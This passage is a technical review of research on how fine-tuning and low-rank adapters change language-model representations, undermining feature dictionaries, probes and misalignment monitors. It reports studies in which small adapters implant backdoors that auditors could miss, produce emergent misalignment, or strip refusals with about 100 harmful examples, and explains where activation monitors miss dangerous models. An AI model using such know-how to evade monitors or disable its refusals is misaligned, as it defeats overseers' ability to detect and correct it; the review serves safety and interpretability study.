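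They interpret this as feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps most of the old features but changes when they fire. To show that this matters, they studied how the chat version of Gemma-2-2B refuses harmful requests. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. Removing it makes the model comply, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. The researchers computed this direction from the chat model, then tried to rebuild it from features in a dictionary trained on the base model.

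One set of features contained the 64 that responded most strongly to harmful requests, relative to harmless ones, in the base model. The other contained the 64 that did so in the chat model. Only five features were in both sets.

| | 64 features picked on the base model | 64 features picked on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true refusal direction | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the rebuilt direction | about 70% | about 10% |
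| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | under 5% | about 50% |

Removing the true direction also left about 10% of responses safe, so the second set captured the part that matters for refusal, while the first set mostly missed it. If an auditor had labelled the base model's "harmful request" features and kept monitoring them after the update, 59 of those features would have been outside the chat model's top 64.

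Part of the mismatch may come from formatting. The researchers read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template, but they used a plainer layout for the base model, which has no such template. Still, an auditor who moves from a base model to a chat model would normally face the same change of format. The researchers also studied only one behaviour in one model.

A feature label such as "harmful request" describes when the feature fires. Reconstruction tests only whether some combination of the dictionary's directions adds up to the activation. A dictionary with 65,536 directions allows a great many combinations, so reconstruction can be close even if the label is no longer accurate.

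An experiment on images shows the gap between the two more cleanly. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and applied a dictionary from the original model to the results:

| Model | Variance left unexplained | Share of original active features kept |
|---|---|---|
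| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on activation drift | 0.23 | 0.67 |

With the penalty, reconstruction was almost as good as on the original model, but a third of the features had changed. Someone who looked only at the unexplained variance would have missed this change.

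### How large these feature changes are

Even a high cosine between old and new activations can accompany large changes in the features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fully fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and ran public dictionaries for the original model on all of them. This table compares the original and fine-tuned models at layer 22 of 26, using the largest dictionary:

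| Task | Training examples | Cosine between activations | Cosine between codes after 400 examples | Cosine between codes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.762 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | – | 0.873 |

The code, or list of feature values, changed much more than the activation did, and most of the change came early in training. Earlier layers changed less. For logical inference, the final cosine similarity between codes was 0.874 at layer 7.

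Even a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so if the old and new activations have the same length, the shift between them is 28% as long as the activation itself. The size of the shift also does not reliably predict how much the codes change. Refusal training moved the activations slightly less than tool training did, but it changed the codes far more. This comparison is rough because Chopra evaluated each model on its own task and had only 13 test examples for tool calling.

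Some of the contrast between activations and codes arises because a feature in these dictionaries has a value of zero until its score passes a threshold. When the score is close to the threshold, a tiny shift can turn the feature on or off, so a code can change even if the update has nothing to do with the features involved. Random shifts of the same length would provide a useful baseline by showing how many features switch simply because the activations moved. Without that baseline, a code cosine of 0.557 shows that the dictionary's readings changed, but not that fine-tuning rewrote the model's concepts.

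### Why reconstruction can miss the problem

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain the gap with a simplified dictionary. It has no sparsity and keeps only k directions, the ones along which activations vary most. If W is the matrix whose columns are these directions, all at right angles to one another, the reconstruction of a centred activation h is

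ĥ = WWᵀh

After an update, the best k directions may be different. Gupte and colleagues prove that the extra squared error from using the old ones is at least

γ × (sin²θ₁ + sin²θ₂ + … + sin²θₖ)

The angles measure how far the new best subspace has turned away from the old one, and γ is the gap in variance between the weakest direction the dictionary keeps and the strongest one it leaves out. The upper limit has the same form, with the full range of variances in place of γ. Because the sines are squared, small turns add very little error, which makes reconstruction error a poor indicator of moderate drift. For example, a turn of 10 degrees in one direction adds only 0.03 to the sum.

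A second result concerns refitting. Suppose a retrained dictionary has the directions W' = WQ, where Q is any rotation among the k features. Its reconstruction is

W'W'ᵀh = WQQᵀWᵀh = WWᵀh

which is exactly what the old dictionary gave, but the values of the individual features have changed. If one old feature responded to French and another to legal language, a 45-degree rotation of the pair gives two features that both respond to French, each at 71% of the original strength. A classifier that uses both can still identify French perfectly well. The label "French" no longer fits either of them.

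Real dictionaries also limit or penalize the number of active features, which discourages this kind of mixing. The proof shows that a dictionary can reconstruct well even when its labels are useless, but it doesn't show that refitting always ruins the labels.

Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, each time on text that the previous version had generated. They also trained a control version of each model on the same amount of real text. Compared with the controls, the old dictionaries got steadily worse at describing the models trained on generated text. In Gemma-2-2B, the decline was severe at a late layer but very small at an early one.

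Further training of the dictionaries closed most of the reconstruction gap. In Pythia, however, classifiers limited to one, two or five features still did worse than in the control, although classifiers using every feature did about as well. The model still had the information, but it was no longer held in a small set of features. Gemma-2-2B showed no consistent loss of this kind after refitting.

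This was a harsher update than most developers would release. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was more than twice the control's. The team also trained each model only once. But even after a milder update, refitting a dictionary does not update its labels, so researchers should check them again.

### What an adapter study on Gemma-2-9B measured

None of the results so far involve adapters. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* is the most directly relevant study, but its measurements support its warning about base-model dictionaries less well than they appear to.

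Its main test was to reconstruct Δh, the difference between the adapted and base activations, using a public dictionary for the base model. The reconstruction error had a larger norm than Δh at every layer and every rank, so returning zero would have been more accurate.

The dictionary was trained on full activations, not on differences between them. It adds a constant offset to everything it reconstructs, which suits full activations because they share a large average. A difference has no such average. If its length is 18 and the dictionary returns an unrelated vector of length 41, the error will be more than twice as long as the difference, even if the adapter wrote along a direction that is in the dictionary.

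The published numbers allow a check. Suppose the dictionary returned a vector of length m at right angles to every difference. The relative error would then be

√(1 + (m/|Δh|)²)

and one can work backwards from the reported errors to find m:

| Layer | Average length of Δh, rank 4 and rank 32 | Relative error, rank 4 and rank 32 | Implied m, rank 4 and rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 and 22 | 2.46 and 2.15 | 41 and 42 |
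| 10 | 35 and 40 | 1.57 and 1.48 | 42 and 44 |
| 18 | 61 and 74 | 1.28 and 1.23 | 49 and 53 |
| 22 | 81 and 93 | 1.18 and 1.13 | 50 and 50 |
| 32 | 188 and 193 | 1.26 and 1.49 | 144 and 214 |
| 38 | 321 and 331 | 1.14 and 1.22 | 174 and 229 |

In the first four layers, m is almost the same for both ranks. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the errors there mostly reflect a fixed output from the dictionary and are weak evidence about the adapters. At layers 32 and 38, m grows with rank, so something else must contribute to the errors.

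A fairer test would compare the dictionary's errors on the full activations of both models. These activations were very similar overall, scoring at least 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on a standard similarity measure at the listed layers, so the errors might well have been only slightly larger on the adapted model.

### Adapter features that look random

The same study also trained new dictionaries on the differences and matched each new feature to the most similar of the 16,384 features in the base dictionary. The median cosine similarity of these matches was between 0.0655 and 0.0671, whatever the rank. According to the study, this is barely above the value for random directions, which it gives as approximately zero, and is evidence that adapters use different features from the base model.

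Zero is the average cosine for a single random pair. The best of 16,384 tries will be higher. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of

1/√3584 = 0.0167

The largest of 16,384 draws from a normal distribution has a median of about 3.93 standard deviations, so the chance level for a best match is

3.93 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.066

The study found this value. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives the baseline the same way, from the largest of many random cosines, and reports predictions within 0.03% of simulated values.

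The study's other geometric measure compared the subspaces spanned by the 256 main directions of each dictionary. The average angle between them was 73.7 degrees, compared with about 77 degrees for two random 256-dimensional subspaces of the same space. If anything, the adapter features were slightly closer to the base features than chance.

These results are equally compatible with adapters that use wholly new directions and with new dictionaries that had not yet learned any meaningful directions. Liu found that a dictionary's reconstruction error can level off within tens of passes through its data, while its feature directions still match those from another training run no better than random directions would. In a small model trained on arithmetic, the error stopped falling by pass 20, but the match between runs kept improving for more than 1,000 passes. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of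 Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also reports that, when computing resources are limited, reconstruction looks finished while the similarity between runs is within 1.5% of the random baseline.

The adapter study trained its dictionaries for ten passes over about a million activations. If that was too little training, it would explain why their features looked random. It would also explain why the geometry was nearly identical at every rank, since directions that have hardly moved from a random start look the same whatever the data. The study acknowledges that it did not compare two dictionaries trained separately on the base model, which would settle the question. It also reports that its adapters did not change the model's answers to test prompts, so there may have been little change for any dictionary to find.

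### Other constrained updates

Stronger evidence of a problem with adapters comes from image models. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift*, a 2026 workshop paper, used the same general-purpose dictionary to compare the original CLIP with LoRA-adapted versions. The dictionary became unreliable on the adapted models as the images became less like ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Its reconstructions got worse, the model became less accurate when working from them, and the features became less specific to particular classes of image.

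Retraining the dictionary on the adapted model's activations recovered much of the loss. But those activations came from new images as well as a new model, so the recovery alone doesn't show how much of the original problem the adapter caused. In Galichin and colleagues' tests on language models, changing the text did more harm than changing the model, and the change of images could similarly have done more harm here.

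The old dictionary seems to have remained more useful after another small update. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied methods that keep CLIP's weights frozen and train only a few extra input vectors. The dictionary's concepts changed slightly in strength, and concepts already in the original model could explain most of the performance gain. The adapted model had mainly learned to connect old concepts with different images.

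An adapter can also add new directions to a model's activations. Wang, He and Ling, in *From Behavior to Geometry*, trained LoRA adapters to decide which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses. They found new directions in the middle layers that separate the senses, concentrated at the tokens that matter for the task. There is no particular reason to expect a dictionary trained on the base model to contain such directions, although a combination of its existing features might approximate them.

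Information from an update can also be in the part of the activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tested whether a classifier could tell which documents had been in the fine-tuning data of Pythia models. The classifier did worse with a dictionary's reconstruction than with the full activation, and much of the missing signal was in the reconstruction error. This failure of coverage can occur even when the average error is small, because the evidence of a particular document may account for very little of the activation's variance.

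These studies show that a small, constrained update can leave a dictionary usable or make it unreliable. They don't show that adapters are better for dictionaries than full fine-tuning, because none of them trains both kinds of model on the same data and runs the same frozen dictionary on each. The experiments on probes also lack an equivalent comparison.

### Retraining a dictionary also moves its features

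Researchers often update a feature dictionary alongside the model, rather than keeping the old one frozen, and track how its features move. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) relies on activations changing gradually during training. At each checkpoint, or saved version of the model, it starts from the previous dictionary and trains it a little further. Feature 512 at one checkpoint then usually corresponds to feature 512 at the next, and the angle between the two appears to measure how much the model's representation has changed.

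But the dictionary has also had more training. Training uses random batches of data and rarely reaches a perfect solution, so more training would move the features even if the model had not changed.

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, measures how much retraining alone moves a feature dictionary. The control retrains the base model's dictionary by the usual recipe, but on activations from the unchanged base model. The release compares the resulting movement with the movement seen when a small language model went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems.

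At layer 18, with one common type of dictionary, retraining the dictionary accounted for 95.1% of the apparent drift in the model. Correcting for features that had not moved lowered the figure to 91.3%. The researchers repeated the dictionary training with many random seeds but ran the fine-tuning only once, so the percentage could be quite different for another update. A large update should produce more real drift, which would make the share due to retraining smaller.

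The control matters for any study that compares the directions of separately trained dictionaries, including the one on Gemma-2-9B adapters. Gupte and colleagues accounted for the effect of retraining differently, by retraining dictionaries on both their altered models and their control models. The control is not needed when a dictionary stays frozen, as in the main tests by Galichin and colleagues, Morelli and colleagues, and Chopra, because retraining cannot then explain a change in its readings. A frozen dictionary gives exactly the same code for the same input if the model is unchanged.

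Other methods try to separate the causes from the start. One, described in a 2024 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, retrains a dictionary on the new data and on the new model in separate stages, which helps to isolate the effect of each. The researchers used this method to find features associated with a hidden behaviour they had trained into a model.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid repeated retraining by training one dictionary on activations pooled from the base model and all its later checkpoints. They then freeze the dictionary, so each feature keeps the same direction across checkpoints. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reinforcement learning on mathematics substantially changed the average strength of only about ten features at layer 27. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting, such as the start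 of a new reasoning step. The largest change in any feature was more than four times as large at layer 27 as at layer 6.

A pooled dictionary is more likely to cover what an update adds, because it is trained partly on the updated model. For the same reason, its coverage is not evidence that a dictionary trained before the update still works. A further update could also make the pooled dictionary outdated.

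### Fitting the model to the dictionary

A developer can also use an adapter to make the model work better with a fixed dictionary, rather than refitting the dictionary to a changed model.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replaces a model's activation at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction. This makes the model's predictions worse, because the later layers receive an imperfect copy of their usual input. The method then freezes the dictionary and the original weights, and trains adapters so that the model predicts text well despite the imperfect copy.

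In the tests on public dictionaries for Gemma models, the adapters were only in the layers after the dictionary. After training on just 15 million tokens, they closed at least 30% of the gap in loss, and sometimes as much as 55%. Higher ranks consistently did better, and the adapters were still improving when training ended. The Mistral dictionary described earlier added 0.15 to the base model's loss, so closing 30 to 55% of a gap that size would leave an increase of roughly 0.07 to 0.11.

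This arrangement gives two guarantees that ordinary adapter training lacks. Training changes only the layers after the dictionary, so every feature value for a given text stays the same and the old labels are exactly as accurate as before. Those layers receive only the reconstruction, so no information can bypass the dictionary at its layer through the reconstruction error. Both guarantees cover a single layer, and the second holds only while the reconstruction stays in place, which also keeps any remaining loss in performance.

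These results also don't show what the adapted layers do with the features they receive. An adapter could learn to respond to a harmless-looking combination of features in a harmful way. In these experiments, the adapters learned only to compensate for the dictionary's errors on general text. Teaching the model a new skill under the same restriction would be a harder test.

An adapter can be added to the dictionary instead of the model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trained adapters on a dictionary's own weights and found that rank 2 gave more than half the improvement of fine-tuning the whole dictionary. If the same were true after a model update, refitting would take even less compute, though the feature labels would need to be checked again.

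## How very small adapters cause large changes in behaviour

An adapter can change how a model reasons, gives advice or refuses requests by strengthening or weakening just one direction in the activations that the original model's later layers already respond to. The adapter does not have to contain a skill itself, so its size is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. This also helps explain how a probe can still detect harmful requests in a model that no longer refuses them.

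### A rank-1 adapter as a steering vector

At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the shift in the matrix's output becomes

ΔWx = α(a·x)b

The shift always lies along b, and the input affects only its size and sign. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A rank-1 adapter on a matrix that writes to the residual stream does much the same thing, except that a·x sets the strength separately for each token. The adapter steers everything the model writes if a·x is similar for all text, but mostly steers answers to medical questions if a·x is large only for those.

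Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along one direction exceeds 4. Harmful requests score about 6 and harmless ones about 1. An adapter that subtracts 3 from every score brings the harmful requests down to about 3, so the model stops refusing them, even though its later layers are unchanged. The two groups are still about 5 apart, so a probe that reads this direction ranks them just as accurately as before. In effect, the model applies its own threshold, which can fail in the same way as a probe's.

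Real adapters can work like this even when their rank allows much more. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B for tasks where the model has to infer something that no training example states. In one task, the model learns to pick the risky option in many situations and is then tested on whether it describes itself as a risk-taker.

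The researchers put an adapter on one matrix in a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1. The adapter could write in 64 directions but used essentially one, even on the unrelated passage.

They then trained a single steering vector in place of the adapter, and it did as well or better on three of the four tasks. The fourth involved a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model take risks when it would otherwise play safe. The vector learned the backdoor almost perfectly, judging by new examples like those in training. This is surprising, because a fixed vector adds the same thing with or without the trigger. Neither the vector nor the adapter taught the model to report that it had a backdoor.

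The added vector probably changes the last token's queries, which the attention layers use to select information from earlier tokens. The new queries probably find a match only when the trigger is present. When the researchers restored the original model's queries, the backdoor stopped working. The trigger condition seems to depend on the model's existing attention layers, so an auditor who examined only the added vector could easily miss it.

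Steering vectors can also produce large gains in mathematics. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze each model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 66% to 87%, matching full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from under 1% to 74%, compared with 79% for full fine-tuning.

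The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies the model's existing reasoning skills, based partly on their working assumption that a steering vector can amplify existing features but cannot create new ones. Some of the improvement may also come from better formatting. An answer counted only if the model put it in a box, so a base model that scored under 1% may have been able to solve many of the problems.

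### Learning mathematics with 13 numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained values much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix as follows:

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the strongest singular directions and values of the original matrix, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v, which many of the model's matrices can share. The main experiments used two singular directions per matrix. The update therefore recombines directions that the original matrix already amplifies strongly.

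Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes), and to 95% by training 120. Supervised training, where the model imitates worked answers, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. The researchers suggest that imitation forces a model to learn many details that don't affect whether the answer is correct, while a reward depends only on correctness.

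The starting figure of 76% is doubtful. In a second experiment, the untrained model scored 88.2% on the same test, and 91.8% after training 13 numbers on harder problems. The smaller 3B model is also listed at 76.0%, so the lower baseline may be a mix-up, or the two experiments may have scored answers differently. The average over six mathematics tests is more convincing. Training the 13 numbers raised it from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%.

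Morris and colleagues suggest that such small adapters may work because the model already has the necessary knowledge and needs only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and the researchers mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training. They tested only mathematics, so the result may not extend to tasks that require new knowledge.

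Training only a few numbers can change matrices throughout the model, as with Aghajanyan and colleagues' random projections. These 13 shared numbers alter 196 matrices, seven in each of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 28 layers.

### Emergent misalignment at rank 1

Small adapters can also make a model harmful on subjects far from their training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure answers to coding requests and found that the models then gave harmful replies to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found that incorrect advice caused more of it than insecure code did.

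In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter. They also released training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on different harmful data represent their misalignment along similar directions. Both results fit the idea that a small adapter strengthens something the model already contains.

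In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. The scaling constant α was 256, so small values in A and B could produce a large shift. They asked each saved version of the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. Another model scored the replies out of 100 for alignment and coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

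Misaligned replies increased sharply soon after training on the risky advice began. Rao and colleagues then trained the model on safe financial advice. About 40 examples removed most of the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice misaligned the model again. One direction was enough to cause the misalignment, but how easily it could be removed and restored depended on the length of the answers.

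### Rank has no consistent effect on misalignment

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at several ranks. They estimated a persona direction, the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned replies, and measured how closely each model's activation drift followed it.

| Training method | Misaligned, all replies | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Cosine of drift with persona direction |
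|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | +0.17 |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | – |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | – | −0.10 |

Higher-rank models answered more questions in code, which cannot count as misaligned prose, but the decline remains when only coherent prose is included. The exact rates are less certain than the trend. In a separate comparison over four training runs, rank-32 adapters averaged 3.4%, compared with 5.1% in the table, while full fine-tuning stayed close to zero in every run.

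The effect also depended on the model's size. In the 7B and 14B models, training on insecure code caused misalignment in at most about 2% of replies at any rank. This is consistent with the rank-1 results on the 14B model, because those came from training on financial advice, which seems to cause broad misalignment much more effectively.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found the opposite trend in four smaller models. They trained each one on sycophantic answers, insecure code and bad medical advice, and pooled the results:

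| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 18% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 19% | 25% |
| All four | 7% | 23% | 29% |

Full fine-tuning on two sets of harmful advice also caused misalignment in these models, with all 24 giving misaligned replies between 17% and 37% of the time.

The training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Drake and Eberstadt's 32B model stayed safe under full fine-tuning only when the data was insecure code. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused misalignment in about 22% of replies at 32B and 24% at 7B. The adapters also differed. Nghiem and colleagues adapted only two attention matrices per layer and used 1,000 examples, so their rank-4 adapters may have learned less. They also ran each combination of rank, model and dataset only once.

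A developer can't rely on a low rank to limit a change in behaviour. In one study rank 1 produced the most misalignment of any rank, and in the other rank 4 made nearly a fifth of Mistral's replies misaligned. Raising the rank isn't reliably safer, since it reduced misalignment on insecure code at 32B but increased it in the smaller models.

### Why a lower rank can generalise more broadly

Drake and Eberstadt attribute their trend to a shortcut. A low-rank adapter may have too little capacity to learn a separate rule for writing insecure code. Strengthening a direction that makes the model malicious in general takes less capacity and still fits the training data, because a malicious character would also write insecure code. At higher ranks, the adapter can learn the narrow skill directly, so the shortcut is no longer useful.

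The cosines in the table support this account, since low-rank adapters moved activations towards the persona direction and full fine-tuning moved them slightly away. The researchers also pushed the original model's activations along this direction and measured the slope of the training loss. On insecure code, the slope was −0.52 for the persona direction and about zero for a random direction, so moving towards the persona made the training answers easier to predict. After full fine-tuning, the slope was about −0.004. However, the original model's slope was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the benefit was not specific to insecure code.

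Another experiment changed only the training prompts, to present the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned replies fell from 4.75% to zero. This result fits the explanation well, because a model can learn to write insecure code for a legitimate request without adopting a malicious persona.

The persona direction also affects behaviour directly. Adding it to a different model from the same family made 2.8% of replies misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned replies from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. About half of the misalignment remained, so a single direction does not account for all of it.

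The hardest case for this account is GPT-4o, which becomes broadly misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code is closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B, so learning the task makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned even when the update has enough capacity. They acknowledge that they cannot measure this distance in GPT-4o. Until someone can measure it in advance, developers cannot use the account to predict which new models would be safe.

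### Losing the ability to refuse

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) summarises two proposed explanations: safety training may be brittle, or the original model may have been resistant to it. Under either explanation, an update could damage refusals without targeting them.

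Benign training does not always have this effect. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), an ordinary adapter trained on benign data raised the refusal rate of a 3B Llama model from 82% to 95%. But when 5% of the training examples were harmful, Llama and Qwen models with ordinary adapters refused only 4 to 6% of harmful requests.

Training on harmful examples removes refusals much more reliably. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), 72 to 79% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded after such training. Lee and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on only 100 harmful examples, which reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from over 92% to zero. Their five other models refused at most 6% of harmful requests after the same training.

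Lee and colleagues also tested where the damage lay by running the original and damaged models on the same tokens and replacing the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's. Doing this at an early layer had little effect, but doing it at a layer from about the middle of Llama's 32 onwards restored refusals. The upper layers, which the adapter had also changed, could therefore still produce a refusal when given the original model's activations, but the damaged model no longer produced the activations needed to trigger one.

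### Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

Frozen probes still gave most harmful prompts higher scores than benign ones in these damaged models, but that is very weak evidence of whether a model will refuse. Lee and colleagues also trained probes on three base models that had never learned to refuse, and these reached AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the corresponding chat models. Most of the signal the probes detected was therefore present before safety training and could easily survive the loss of that training.

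Some of the information the probes used was also present in the prompts' wording. A classifier based only on which words a prompt contained reached an AUROC of about 0.84. The frozen probes scored higher in 67 of 72 tests, so they used more than vocabulary, but an AUROC of 0.9 is less impressive against this baseline than against random guessing.

The updates damaged the old alarm thresholds more than the rankings. The old threshold was less accurate the further the average score had moved, measured in standard deviations of the original scores, with a correlation of −0.80. A failed threshold can therefore indicate that an update has moved the model's activations a long way. It does not show whether the model still refuses harmful requests, because the shift that ruins a probe's threshold may not be the one that stops the model from refusing. Re-setting the threshold can repair the probe,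 but it does not make the model less willing to help with harmful requests.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence that recognising harm and producing it are separate abilities in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They searched for weights that help a model write harmful replies but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing 0.0005 to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, greatly reduced harmful replies, even to prompts designed to get around refusals. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the harm. Conversely, damaging refusal left the ability to write harmful replies intact.

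These experiments removed weights instead of training an adapter, but they show that an update may need to change very little of a model to alter its behaviour. A probe for harmful requests could give the same correct readings before and after such a change, but those readings would not predict how the model replies.

Researchers can still use activations on a prompt to help predict behaviour if they build a tool for that purpose. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Some questions seem more likely than others to get misaligned answers after fine-tuning, and the original model's activations already contain information about which ones.

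Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that predicts misalignment during training. It runs 115 neutral prompts through the current model, averages the activations at the last token, and measures how far that average has moved from the original model's along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. A regression model fitted to the measured behaviour of other fine-tuned versions then predicts the rate of misaligned replies from these seven numbers. On three datasets held out from the fitting, the monitor missed 1.8% of the versions with a misalignment rate above 6% and gave false alarms on 2.0% of the rest.

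However, the monitor has the same weakness as simpler probes. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors fitted on adapters to fully fine-tuned models, AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but even the best versions missed about 22% of the dangerous models at the original threshold. Full fine-tuning caused nearly all of its activation drift within ten steps, while adapters took about 60, so the same amount of drift no longer corresponded to the same behaviour.

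The monitor also needed fitting to each model. Monitors fitted on the four smaller models missed between 35% and 100% of dangerous versions of Qwen2.5-14B. When training began from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm, presumably because it measures change from the starting point and the harmful behaviour was already present.

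## Training methods that hold the representation still

A low-rank update can still move activations far and change behaviour a lot, so a developer who wants old inspection tools to keep working might constrain something else. Researchers have tried restricting an adapter's output directions, movement along one chosen direction, the overall drift of the activations, and the model's output probabilities. Most wanted to stop fine-tuning from damaging refusals or earlier skills, not to protect probes and dictionaries, but some of their methods also limit the drift that makes those tools unreliable.

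### Projecting an adapter onto an earlier safety update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, edit an adapter after training. Their method needs the weights of a base model and its chat version. For each matrix, the difference V = W_chat − W_base records what instruction and safety training changed. The method multiplies the adapter's weight delta by a matrix built from V:

ΔW' = CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

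Here ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. The method aims to keep the part of the delta that uses the same directions as the safety training. It edits only the matrices where ΔW and CΔW point in sufficiently different directions, to preserve what the adapter has learned.

Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The model then answered 45% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase. Editing about 11% of the adapted matrices cut this to 9%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8.

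However, C rescales vectors inside its subspace, which a true projection would leave unchanged. It multiplies each of V's output directions by that direction's squared singular value divided by ‖V‖. Over all d output directions, these factors average ‖V‖/d. With 4096 directions, they would average 1 only if ‖V‖ were 4096. For comparison, the entire GPT-3 query matrix that Hu and colleagues measured had a norm of 62. The method therefore probably shrinks the adapter drastically wherever it is applied.

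This would explain the results Hsu and colleagues got when they trained on harmful examples alone and then edited every adapted matrix. The edited model scored almost exactly the same as the original on harmfulness (1.055 versus 1.058 on a scale from 1 to 5) and general quality (6.34 versus 6.31 out of 10). Switching the adapter off would have had much the same effect and also made every old tool valid again.

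They also tried a true projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. If V is square and invertible, this formula gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The projection still reduced harmfulness from 4.66 to 1.18, so either V lacked some directions or rounding errors affected the calculation.

### Penalising movement along the refusal direction

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, constrain the activations during training. At each layer, they subtract the average activation on benign instructions from the average on malicious ones and scale the result to length 1, which gives a refusal direction r. They then record r·h for every token of the training responses before training starts, and penalise any later change:

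loss = task loss + α × Σ|r·h_new − r·h_old|

The penalty sums over all layers and response tokens. If a linear probe's weight vector w equals r, each term is the size of the change in the probe's score, so the penalty comes close to protecting a probe directly.

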